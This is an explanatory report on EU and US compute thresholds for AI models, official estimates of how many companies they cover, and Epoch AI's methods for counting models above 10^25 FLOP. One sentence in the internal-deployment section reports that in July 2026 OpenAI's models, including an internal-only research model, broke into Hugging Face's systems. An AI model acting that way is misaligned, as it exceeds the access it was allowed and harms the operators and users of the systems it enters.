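# How many AI models and companies compute thresholds cover: official expectations and actual counts

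## Compute thresholds and what it means to be covered

A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a law imposes extra requirements on an AI model or the company behind it. The European Union's 2024 AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 arithmetic operations. A US presidential order of October 2023 set one at 10^26, and later American laws have reused that figure.

It has proved hard to say how many models and companies exceed these thresholds. In December 2024, the European Commission wrote in its question-and-answer page *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* that "a handful of companies" developed the models in question. By mid-2025, the research group Epoch AI, which keeps a public database of AI models, had identified 33 models at or above 10^25 operations. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the Commission was counting companies and Epoch AI was counting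 models, eight of which OpenAI had developed. Neither figure gives the number of models on which the law places duties.

### FLOP and training compute

Computers store a floating-point number in a form like scientific notation, as a fixed number of digits scaled by a power of some base. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step with such numbers, such as an addition or multiplication. The AI Act's definition, quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, covers "any mathematical operation or assignment" that involves them. The thresholds for models are set in total operations. Lawyers often write "FLOPS" for this total, but engineers commonly use that spelling for operations per second, which is a speed.

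Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. The American order also required owners to report computing clusters once their theoretical peak reached 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would perform 10^25 operations in about 28 hours and 10^26 in just under 12 days. Real clusters run well below their peak, so they take longer. A later version of the European Commission's questions and answers, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, put the cost of a 10^25-operation training run at tens of millions of euros.

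EU law counts all the compute used in activities meant to raise a model's capabilities before deployment. *Recital 111* of the AI Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles, says these activities include pre-training (the long initial run on a large body of data), generating synthetic training data, and fine-tuning. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), if a developer generates 100 synthetic examples for its own use and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. The Guidelines exclude safety testing and failed experiments that contribute only to what staff know. They also exclude the compute used to train a "parent" model when a developer distils it, which means training another model to imitate it. A small model can therefore gain much of its ability from a very large one and stay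 below the threshold. A mid-sized model can exceed the threshold because of synthetic data that no outsider sees. Both developers and outsiders have to estimate these totals, either from hardware time or from the size of the model and its data.

Legislators had practical reasons to start with compute. A model's abilities are hard to establish in advance, and Recital 111 acknowledges that their full range may become clear only after release. Developers know early how much compute they will use, because they have to set aside the hardware before training begins. Compute also combines the size of the model and the amount of data in a single number, so regulators don't need a separate limit for each. Finally, Epoch AI calls training compute a useful proxy for ability because it is linked to performance on benchmarks, the standard tests of what models can do.

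Compute tracks capability only loosely, though. Recital 111 describes it as only "one of the relevant approximations" for capability, and the European Commission's guidelines call it an imperfect proxy. Better algorithms produce more capable models from the same number of operations, so a model below a fixed threshold may match older models above it. As the largest training runs grow, models just above the threshold also stop being among the most advanced. Compute works better as a first filter than as the legal test, and the AI Act uses it in roughly that way.

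### Two lines, a factor of ten apart

Article 51 of the AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can do a wide range of distinct tasks. Such a model counts as one "with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is presumed to have these capabilities if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can change this threshold.

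A company with a systemic-risk model must evaluate it, including by adversarial testing; assess and reduce its risks; report serious incidents; and protect it against cyberattack. Providers of other general-purpose models have much lighter duties. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, points out that they have no comparable duty to monitor their models after release or to report incidents.

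The US threshold came from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports on any model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data (Federal Register, 2023). These thresholds were to apply until the Secretary defined others. Companies would report their training plans, their protection of the model's weights (its learned parameters) and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* (Smith, Stanley and colleagues, 2024) notes that the order obliged developers to report the tests they had carried out, whereas the EU's AI Act obliges them to carry out tests.

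The American threshold of 10^26 is ten times the European threshold of 10^25, so a count of models above the European threshold doesn't show how many are above the American one. On Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, only two of the 33 models had estimates above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26, an estimate that Epoch AI marked as speculative. Eight others had no numerical estimate, so the true number may have been higher. An American official who expected very few models above 10^26 and a researcher who found dozens above 10^25 could both have been right.

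### Models, companies and filings

The question of how many AI models a threshold catches can refer to at least four quantities.

The simplest count is the number of models above the threshold, regardless of who made them or where they are sold. Trackers such as Epoch AI estimate this number from the outside and can include only publicly known models. Their totals also depend on what they treat as a model. Epoch AI did not count variants and fine-tuned versions separately, but it included Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta was still training.

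The number of models legally covered, meaning subject to a law's duties, differs from the number above a compute threshold. Under the AI Act, a covered model must be general-purpose, so a system that can only play chess is excluded however much compute went into it. Someone must also place the model on the EU market, which means making it available there for the first time as part of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. Offering it through a programming interface, as a download or in a chatbot counts, and a free and open-source licence does not exempt a systemic-risk model. A provider may contest the presumption of systemic risk by arguing that its model falls short of the most advanced ones, but it must prove this, and the European Commission does not accept safeguards as grounds for removing a model from the category. Deadlines for covered models also vary, since providers have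 until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

For these reasons, fewer models are covered than exceed the threshold. However, the Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as a systemic-risk model if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, based on criteria such as its number of users.

The AI Act's duties fall on the provider, which is the company or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. One provider can be responsible for many models. The provider is usually the original developer. But if a developer outside the EU has clearly ruled out any use of its model in the EU, a customer who builds the model into a product and sells it there becomes the provider. Under a rule of thumb in the guidelines, a company also becomes a provider if it modifies someone else's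 model using more than a third of the compute that went into the original.

The number of filings a regulator receives can differ from the number of models or companies covered. In the EU, a provider notifies the Commission of each model that meets or will meet the threshold. A rule proposed by the US Department of Commerce in the Federal Register (2024) would have collected notices by company and by quarter. A company with three training runs above 10^26 in the same quarter would have sent one notice. A company with a single run would have sent one notice and then, in each of the next seven quarters, a statement that it had nothing to report, for a total of eight filings about one model.

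A hypothetical company, Corvane, shows how much these numbers can differ. Corvane is an American developer with three general-purpose models, all released after August 2025: Alder (3 × 10^25 FLOP), Birch (6 × 10^25) and Cedar (2 × 10^26). It sells Alder and Birch in the EU and the United States, but sells Cedar only in the United States. The example also assumes that the American reporting scheme went ahead as proposed and that Cedar's training run appeared in a single quarterly notice.

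| | EU line (10^25) | US line (10^26) |
|---|---|---|
| Models above the line | 3 | 1 (Cedar) |
| Models covered | 2 (Alder and Birch) | 1 (Cedar) |
| Companies responsible | 1 | 1 |
| Filings | 2 notifications | 8 over two years |

A tracker would list three Corvane models above the EU compute threshold. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models, would deal with two models and one company. The American scheme covers only the model that Corvane keeps out of Europe.

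Cedar is less clearly outside the AI Act than it appears in the table. Under the guidelines, a company can place a model on the market without selling it, by using it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. The Act's recitals exempt some purely internal use but, as the European Commission summarises them, not the use of systemic-risk models. Cedar could well be covered if Corvane used it internally to run a service for European customers.

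How far this reasoning extends is unsettled. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum from the safety organisation Apollo Research, sets out four readings under which the Act applies to models that a company deploys only internally. It tests them against possible objections, particularly the Act's exception for scientific research and development. The question became more urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI, an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) uses the case to argue that companies cannot assume that in-house models fall outside the Act. If this is right, the Act covers some models that may never appear on a public tracker.

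### Main events, 2023 to December 2026

- March 2023: OpenAI releases GPT-4, the first model above 10^25 FLOP according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*.
- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, with its reporting line at 10^26 operations.
- 1 August 2024: The AI Act enters into force.
- 11 September 2024: The US Department of Commerce publishes its proposal for quarterly reporting.
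- December 2024: The European Commission's questions and answers refer to "a handful of companies".
- 20 January 2025: President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110. The policy database entry AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* lists it as defunct.
- Mid-2025: Epoch AI's count stands at 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP.
- 18 July 2025: The European Commission publishes its guidelines on which models and providers have duties.
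- 2 August 2025: The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models begin to apply.
- 2 June 2026: President Trump signs Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), in the Federal Register. According to the Congressional Research Service, the order calls for a classified benchmarking process to determine which systems are "covered frontier models".
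- 27 July 2026: The consolidated AI Act, with the amendments of the Digital Omnibus, still has the presumption at 10^25 FLOP.
- 2 August 2026: The Commission's power to enforce the duties takes effect, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.
- 24 August 2026: The AI Office sends providers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

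## What officials expected, 2023 to mid-2025

Between December 2023 and July 2025, officials in the EU and the United States gave several estimates, all low, of how many models or companies their compute thresholds covered. The table lists them alongside the working assumption of the independent experts who drafted the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. The American estimate comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that proposed the quarterly reporting rule in the Federal Register.

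| Date | Who | Estimate | What they counted | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | European Commission | GPT-4 and "likely" Gemini | Models | 10^25 FLOP |
| September 2024 | Bureau of Industry and Security | Between zero and 15 | Companies above a model or cluster threshold | 10^26 operations, or a cluster capable of more than 10^20 per second |
| November 2024 to March 2025 | Drafters of the Code of Practice | "A small number" | Systemic-risk models, and their providers | 10^25 FLOP |
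| December 2024 and March 2025 | European Commission | "A handful" | Companies developing systemic-risk models | 10^25 FLOP |
| Spring 2025, repeated in July | Drafters of the Code of Practice | About 5 to 15 | Providers with systemic-risk duties | 10^25 FLOP |

Both numerical ranges count companies, as does the Commission's "handful". Only two entries refer to models. In December 2023 the Commission named two models that it thought were above the threshold at the time, and the Code's drafters later assumed that there would be few systemic-risk models but gave no number. None of the entries is a forecast of how many models would exceed a threshold in a later year, but when the drafters repeated their company figure in July 2025, they cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed 10^25 FLOP within a few years.

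The difference between counting models and counting companies grows over time. If ten companies each released two models above the threshold every year, there would be 60 such models after three years but still only ten companies. An official who correctly expected the threshold to cover "a handful of companies" could still find that it covered many models.

### December 2023: GPT-4 and probably Gemini

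EU negotiators reached a political agreement on the AI Act on 8 December 2023. They had taken up the idea of a compute threshold late in the talks. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an early analysis of the deal, reports that they debated values between 10^21 and 10^26 FLOP before settling on 10^25. According to the analysis, the stricter rules were aimed at a small number of players, and any compute threshold would become less useful as smaller models improved.

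The European Commission explained its choice a few days later in a set of questions and answers. The English version, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), says the threshold captured the most advanced general-purpose models of the day, "namely OpenAI's GPT-4 and likely Google DeepMind's Gemini". The German version on the Commission's website, *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023), is dated 12 December and names the same two models.

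The two models came from two companies, so counting models or companies gave the same number. The Commission was describing the market at the time, and it added that the AI Office could raise or lower the threshold as researchers got better at measuring capabilities, or as the compute needed for a given level of performance changed.

The evidence for this first estimate was thin. The word "likely" suggests that the Commission did not have a firm compute figure for Gemini. According to TechCrunch's *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*, Commission officials told journalists that month that they had chosen the number to capture the current generation of frontier models, but that negotiators had not discussed whether it would apply to particular models such as GPT-4 or Gemini. They also said that no official compute figures existed for such models. The Commission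 therefore seems to have named the two models based on its own reading of outside estimates, not on anything the negotiators had worked out in advance.

An outside expert, the law professor Philipp Hacker (2023), reached nearly the same result. He wrote on 9 December that, to his knowledge, only GPT-4, potentially Gemini and "perhaps one or two other models" exceeded 10^25 FLOP, which makes four at most. He pointed to a study by The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance. Hacker saw the short list as a reason to think the threshold was too high, and worried that the EU's stricter rules would reach too few models.

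### "A handful of companies"

By the end of 2024, the European Commission had written in its questions and answers on general-purpose AI that "a handful of companies" currently developed systemic-risk models, "although this may also change over time". When it updated the page around the time of the Code's third draft in March 2025, it kept the statement but changed the ending to "although this may change in the future". Both versions describe the present and give no direction or rate of change.

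The statement is about companies that develop systemic-risk models, a slightly different group from companies with models trained on more than 10^25 FLOP. The two groups should be nearly identical as long as few providers contest the presumption and the Commission designates few models below the threshold.

The Commission did not list the companies or say how it had counted them. The closest thing to evidence on the page is its statement, based on a study by Epoch AI, that a training run at the threshold costs tens of millions of euros. Most businesses can't spend that much on a single run, which is a plausible reason to expect few companies, but the figure doesn't show how many can. The sum is modest for a large technology company, and some start-ups raise far more. The price of a fixed number of operations also tends to fall as chips improve. And the cost of one run doesn't show how many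 runs a company that can afford it will carry out.

The number of providers also depended on when someone who modifies another developer's model becomes a provider, which the Commission had not yet settled. Many organisations and individuals fine-tune or otherwise modify existing models. If each of them became the provider of a new systemic-risk model, the "handful" could grow quickly without any new company training a large model from scratch. In late 2024 the Commission wrote only that it might limit modifiers' duties. By March 2025 it held that the systemic-risk duties should apply to them "only in clearly specified cases", with details to follow. The one-third rule of thumb did not arrive until July 2025. Before then, a low estimate of provider numbers depended on the assumption that the Commission would treat few modifiers as providers.

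Other Commission pages from the period are similarly imprecise. When the Commission announced the third draft of the Code in March 2025, it described the safety section as relevant to "a small number of providers". In its questions and answers on the final Code, it referred to "a limited number of providers".

### The Code drafters' 5 to 15 providers

The more precise figure of 5 to 15 providers was a working assumption of the experts whom the Commission had appointed to lead the drafting of the Code, who worked independently of the Commission. It was not the Commission's own figure. These chairs and vice-chairs, among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, came from academia, industry and policymaking. Three of the four working groups wrote the part of the Code that applies only to systemic-risk models.

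The drafters needed some idea of how many companies they were writing for, because detailed risk assessments and outside evaluations may be reasonable for a few very rich companies but excessive for several dozen smaller ones. The third draft contained two commitments for all providers of general-purpose models and 16 more for providers of systemic-risk models.

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), published in November, assumed there would be "a small number" of both systemic-risk models and providers. It warned that if the numbers grew, later drafts might need significant changes, such as a system of tiers that focused on the models with the largest risks. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), open for comment until 15 January, repeated the assumption and the warning.

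The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) kept the assumption but dropped the warning about tiers. The drafters wrote instead that information the AI Office provided alongside the draft seemed to confirm the assumption. If they meant the updated questions and answers, the confirmation was weak, because the only count the Commission gave there was its "handful" of companies. That could not confirm the other half of the assumption, that there would be few systemic-risk models.

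At about the same time, the drafters of the Code of Practice publicly acknowledged that its safety section would matter only to 5 to 15 well-resourced companies "at any given point in time", according to *Toward a Code of Practice for GPAI Models that supports Downstream providers*, a response to the third draft by the appliedAI Institute for Europe, a German nonprofit. The institute welcomed the acknowledgement and wanted the AI Office to reconsider whether the duties were proportionate if significantly more companies turned out to be covered, particularly European ones. The Commission's estimate described the present and allowed for change, whereas the phrase "at any given point in time" suggests the drafters expected their range to hold as newer models replaced older ones.

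In July 2025, when the Commission published the final Code, the chairs and vice-chairs responsible for its Safety & Security chapter wrote that they had been drafting it "assuming only about 5-15 providers" would have systemic-risk duties. They said they had repeatedly stated this assumption in public and directly to the AI Office. Their statement appears at the top of the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the chapter.

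The drafters based their expectation on a reading of the AI Act, which ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Only a limited number of companies can be at or near the frontier at once, so on this reading the number of companies covered stays small however many models have passed 10^25 FLOP. The drafters did not derive the range of 5 to 15 from a list of models or explain why they chose it over, say, 3 to 10.

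This makes the assumption hard to test against a tracker count. If more than 15 companies had models above the threshold, the drafters could reply that some of those models were no longer among the most advanced, and that the threshold no longer matched the definition it was meant to serve. They made roughly this argument themselves, saying that the threshold might have been appropriate when the Act passed and "it applied to a handful of models", but that it might soon cover many models behind the frontier. They therefore urged the Commission to keep the scope of the duties narrow.

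The presumption at 10^25 FLOP is also part of the law, so a provider whose model exceeds the threshold has to notify the Commission and comply unless it successfully contests the classification, whatever the drafters intended. In assuming 5 to 15 providers, the drafters were partly making a prediction about the industry and partly expecting the Commission to act to keep the group small.

### The American estimate of zero to 15 companies

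The Bureau of Industry and Security used a threshold ten times higher. Its press release of 9 September 2024, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers*, described the rule as a requirement for "the world's leading AI developers and cloud providers". In the text of the rule, published two days later, the Bureau put the number of companies above its thresholds at "between zero and 15" and described them all as well-resourced technology companies.

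The Bureau's range covers both companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations and owners of computing clusters that can perform more than 10^20 operations per second and have networking faster than 300 gigabits per second. A cloud company that rented out such a cluster would count even if it had never trained a model. Some companies would belong to both groups, and the Bureau gave no breakdown.

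The estimate also covers only the United States. The proposed rule applied to American citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under US law (including their foreign branches), and anyone in the country. A French or Chinese developer with no American presence would not have counted.

The Bureau commented on models once, writing in the Federal Register that its threshold "currently exceeds all or virtually all models in use" and citing Epoch AI's April 2024 survey of large models. If so, few if any of the 15 companies at the top of the range could have qualified through a model already in use. Most would have to be cluster owners or developers with large unreleased models.

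Epoch AI's survey was reasonable evidence about public models, but it was five months old and could not cover models that companies were training in private. This gap was serious because the rule would have required companies to report training runs under way or planned for the next six months. A statement about models in use was therefore of limited help in estimating how many companies would soon have to report.

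The Bureau had a better source in the mandatory survey it had sent on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, models covered by the order. It did not cite the answers as the basis for its range, possibly because the law treats them as confidential business information.

The Bureau had already questioned the leading developers, yet its estimate of "between zero and 15" companies was wide, probably because of the estimate's purpose. It appears in a part of the rule where the Bureau had to consider the effect on small businesses. The Bureau noted that a small business has at most $47 million in annual revenue, with a lower limit in some industries. It only needed to show that companies with enough computing power to cross its thresholds would be larger than that, so it had little need for a precise count.

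The Bureau also estimated that the paperwork would take all new respondents a total of 5,000 hours a year, equivalent to about two and a half full-time jobs. That comes to about 333 hours each for 15 companies, or 1,000 hours each for five. Since the estimate was above zero, the Bureau presumably expected at least some companies to report.

These hours include only the companies' time, not the time Bureau staff would spend reading the reports. Companies would probably have spent much of their time on the second stage of the process. The first stage was a quarterly notice sent by email. In the second, the Bureau would send detailed questions on the subjects listed in the presidential order, and the company would have 30 days to answer. It would then have seven days to respond to any request for clarification.

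The Bureau expected more companies to meet the conditions over the next few years as AI advanced. But President Biden's order required the Secretary of Commerce to keep those conditions up to date, and the Bureau noted that updates might limit how many more companies had to report. It did not say when it would make an update or how many companies would prompt one.

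## Counting the models above 10^25 FLOP, 2023 to mid-2025

The number of publicly known models above 10^25 FLOP grew from 4 at the end of 2023 to 24 at the end of 2024, about 30 in April 2025 and 33 in mid-2025. The mid-2025 figure comes from an Epoch AI list that gives a short justification for most of its entries. Few developers disclose their training compute, so outsiders had to estimate it for most of these models.

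The table compares the series with the models on the mid-2025 list, sorted by when their developers announced them.

| Date | Count | Models on the mid-2025 list already announced |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 4 | 4 |
| End of 2024 | 24 | 22 |
| April 2025 | About 30 | 30 |
| Mid-2025 | 33 | 33 |

The four models from 2023 are OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, Inflection AI's Inflection-2, and Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. That is two more than the European Commission named in December 2023 and matches the upper end of Philipp Hacker's guess that month.

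The figure of 24 models for the end of 2024 is slightly higher than the later list supports, as only 22 models on that list date from before 2025. Differences in dating can explain small gaps like this. For example, OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but released it in April 2025, so counting by release date would lower the 22 to 21. Epoch AI wrote that developers announced roughly two models above the threshold per month during 2024. Either total is compatible with that, since growth from 4 to 24 is 1.7 models a month and growth from 4 to 22 is 1.5.

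### Differences between the datasets

Epoch AI sorts the models in its database into several overlapping datasets. The "large-scale" dataset covers models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. The "notable" dataset covers models that advanced the state of the art, attracted many citations or users, cost a lot to train, or mattered historically. The "frontier" dataset originally covered models that were among the ten largest by training compute when they came out, but Epoch AI later narrowed this to the top five.

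The count depends more on how models with undisclosed compute are treated than on these definitions. When Rahman, Owen and You introduced the large-scale dataset in *Tracking large-scale AI models* (April 2024), it contained 81 models. They listed another 86 in a separate table because these might have exceeded 10^23 FLOP, but their developers had not released enough detail to confirm it. Anthropic's Claude 3 and OpenAI's video generator Sora were missing from the main dataset for this reason.

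This helps to explain a large discrepancy between Epoch AI's publications. *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024), last updated that October, put only "a few models" above 10^25 FLOP and named GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra as examples. By then, developers had announced about 19 of the models on the mid-2025 list. The sentence may have dated from the page's first publication in June, but even then the number was about a dozen. Some of the apparent growth between 2024 and 2025 therefore came from Epoch AI's decision to estimate compute for models it had previously set aside, including Claude 3 Opus and Sora.

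Epoch AI based its forecasts only on models in its notable dataset that had compute estimates. This leaves out most models at lower thresholds. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reports at least 324 models that had probably passed 10^23 FLOP. Of these, 156 were notable, and only 84 of the notable models had a specific compute estimate. The undercount is much smaller at 10^25 FLOP, because models close to the largest training runs nearly always qualify as notable, but it will grow as the largest runs move further above that threshold.

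### How Epoch AI finds candidates

For the mid-2025 list, Epoch AI searched recent releases from leading developers, the top of benchmark leaderboards, and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face. It exhaustively checked releases from Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance because these seven companies were known to have enough hardware for very large training runs. It checked other developers in its database more briefly.

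Epoch AI used the leaderboards to find large models from less well-known developers. It took the lowest score among three models that it believed had reached 10^25 FLOP (the original GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra) and looked for other models that matched or beat it. The tests included MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on a broad range of subjects, and GPQA, which has difficult science questions. On two leaderboards focused on Chinese models, Epoch AI used a lower cutoff and examined every model that scored above those known to be just under the threshold, such as Meta's Llama 3 70B.

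Video generators have no standard benchmarks, so Epoch AI compared their output with that of Movie Gen, which Meta had trained with slightly less than 10^25 FLOP. Users preferred the output of OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo 2 to Movie Gen's, and both companies had plenty of computing power, so Epoch AI put both models on the list. It found no image, audio, biology or game-playing models at this scale.

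The search works well for large models that perform well. It could miss a mediocre model trained with 10^25 FLOP if the company published few details, since the model would rank too low on the leaderboards to attract attention. The earlier search by Rahman and colleagues was broader in some respects. They searched the web in 15 languages besides English, read the first 100 results for each keyword, and found many unfamiliar large models, particularly through Chinese searches. However, they were looking for models above 10^23 FLOP, which are far more common and often much more obscure.

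### Estimating compute from parameters and data

The most reliable estimates start from the size of the model and the amount of training data. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, a standard model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, for a total of six:

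training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Llama 3.1 405B is a convenient example because Meta's Llama Team (2024), in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, published both numbers. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta reports the same total. A model of this size passes the EU threshold after training on about 4.1 trillion tokens, roughly a quarter of the data Meta used. The 70-billion-parameter model in the same family, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, comes to 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold.

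The formula needs some adjustments. If developers pass the same data through the model several times, each pass counts. In a "mixture-of-experts" model, only some of the parameters are used to process any given token, so the calculation should include only those. According to *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to its methods, this calculation is preferable to one based on hardware when enough information is available, because it doesn't require a guess about how efficiently the chips ran.

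Even an accurate estimate may be lower than the total that counts under the AI Act, because Epoch AI records fine-tuning compute separately from its main figure. A model listed at 9 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore be above the Act's threshold.

### Estimating compute from hardware or cost

When a developer doesn't disclose a model's size or data, analysts can estimate its training compute from the hardware. They multiply the number of chips by the training time, the peak speed of each chip, and the share of that peak the chips achieved. This share, called utilisation, is typically 30 to 50% in large training runs.

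Epoch AI illustrates the method with ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI reported took about 2,500 chip-days to train on Nvidia V100s. A V100 can perform up to 125 trillion operations per second in the number format that OpenAI probably used. At 30% utilisation, the total is 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP, and at 50% it is about 1.4 × 10^22. ImageGPT is so far below the EU threshold that an error of this size does not matter, but it could change whether a model close to the threshold is counted as above it.

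Epoch AI also estimated GPT-4's training compute, 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, from hardware and training time, but had to rely on secondhand reports for the approximate length of training. For xAI's Grok-2 and Grok-3, it used training time, available hardware and public statements by the company and Elon Musk.

Some estimates start from the cost of training. For Mistral Large, Epoch AI combined the known training cost with prices from the cloud company Scaleway. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars", which Epoch AI converted into a range from 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. The listed figure, 3.4 × 10^25, is near the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale. Although the top of the range is nine times the bottom, almost any reading of "a few tens of millions" puts the model above the EU threshold.

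### Estimating compute from benchmark scores

For several important models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the developers disclosed too little for any of these calculations. Epoch AI inferred their compute from their benchmark scores. The procedure, as Epoch AI describes it, has four steps:

1. Collect benchmark scores for models whose training compute is known, and for the models in question.
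2. For each benchmark, fit an S-shaped curve (a sigmoid) that relates training compute to the score. Scores rise slowly at first, then quickly, and then level off as models approach the maximum.
3. Read each curve backwards. If a model scored 80% on a test, find the amount of compute at which the curve reaches 80%.
4. Take the median of the results from all available benchmarks.

If three benchmarks imply 1.4, 2.0 and 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP for the same model, the estimate is the median, 2.0 × 10^25. The high third result would raise an average but does not affect the median. The method is least reliable near the top of a curve, where a difference of a point or two in the score can correspond to a large difference in compute.

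Better algorithms are a more serious problem, because if the known models are mostly old and inefficient, the curve will overestimate the compute behind a new one. Epoch AI therefore used only reference models that were at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It didn't apply the method to Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the other models and had probably benefited from further algorithmic progress. It also excluded "reasoning" models such as o1, because their scores reflect both their training and the extra computation they use to work through a problem when answering.

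Epoch AI tested the method by fitting the curves without some models whose compute was known, then comparing the estimates for those models with the true values. In one test it left out the whole Llama 3 family.

| Model left out | Actual compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 times too high |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 times too high |
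| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 times too high |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 1.5 times too low |
| Llama 3 family: 8B | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 2.1 times too low |
| Llama 3 family: 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 times too high |
| Llama 3 family: 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 times too high |

The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. Epoch AI calls them "fairly speculative" but still useful.

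The direction of the errors matters as much as their size when counting models above a threshold. Five of the seven estimates were too high. Two of the five models that were actually below 10^25 FLOP (Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B) were estimated to be above it. The only model actually above it, Llama 3.1 405B, was also estimated to be above it in both tests. Seven estimates are too few to establish a consistent bias, but they give some reason to suspect that the method adds more models to the list than it removes.

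Epoch AI seems to have estimated training compute mainly from benchmark scores for about seven of the 33 models, and it combined scores with evidence about hardware for at least two others. Three of the seven estimates, those for Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4 Turbo, are within a factor of 2.2 of the threshold. The Claude 3 Opus estimate has some independent support, since Epoch AI notes that the model's training compute is known to be similar to GPT-4's.

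### How certain the 33 are

Epoch AI gave each model one of three labels.

| Label | Models | Main evidence | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-precision | 9 | Reported compute, model size and data, or hardware and training time | Llama 3.1 405B, Inflection-2, Grok-3 |
| Low-precision | 14 | Benchmark scores, cost, or partial information about size, data or hardware | GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
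| Speculative | 10 | Comparison with similar models, and the developer's resources | o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Veo 3 |

The labels seem to correspond to the three confidence levels in Epoch AI's wider database, which have slightly different names. In that database, Epoch AI is 90% confident that the true value is within a factor of 3 of the estimate at the highest level, 10 at the middle level and about 31 at the lowest. The match isn't exact, since Epoch AI's guide to its methods uses GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate, but the list of 33 labels it low-precision.

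These labels describe how well Epoch AI knows a model's training compute, not how likely the model is to be above 10^25 FLOP. Inflection-2 has a high-precision estimate because its developer reported the figure, but that figure is 1.0 × 10^25, which is at the threshold. The AI Act's presumption applies only above the threshold, so a small rounding difference could change whether it applies. Gemini 2.5 Pro has no numerical estimate, but it would be surprising if Google had trained its leading model of early 2025 with less compute than Inflection used in 2023.

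Many of the estimates are close to the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Of the 25 models with an estimate, 12 are at 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP or less, and six of those are at 1.2 × 10^25 or less. Modest errors in the estimates could therefore move several models below the threshold.

The count could also be missing models. Epoch AI identified 22 more that it believed were below 10^25 FLOP but could not confidently rule out. For some, the range of plausible compute values included the threshold. For others, Epoch AI had too little information to make an estimate, but the models' rankings and their developers' resources suggested they could be above the threshold. The 22 include the video generators Kling and Seedance.

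The number of publicly known models above the threshold could be anywhere from about 23, if all 22 of these models and all ten speculative ones were below it, to about 55, if all 22 were above it. Counting only the high-precision estimates gives nine. Neither 23 nor 55 is very likely, because 23 requires every speculative model to be below the threshold, including Claude Opus 4, which Epoch AI estimated at 15 times the threshold, and 55 requires Epoch AI to have been wrong about all 22 models it thought were below. The true number was probably much closer to 33, though a count in the high twenties or around 40 would not be surprising.

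### Base models and their variants

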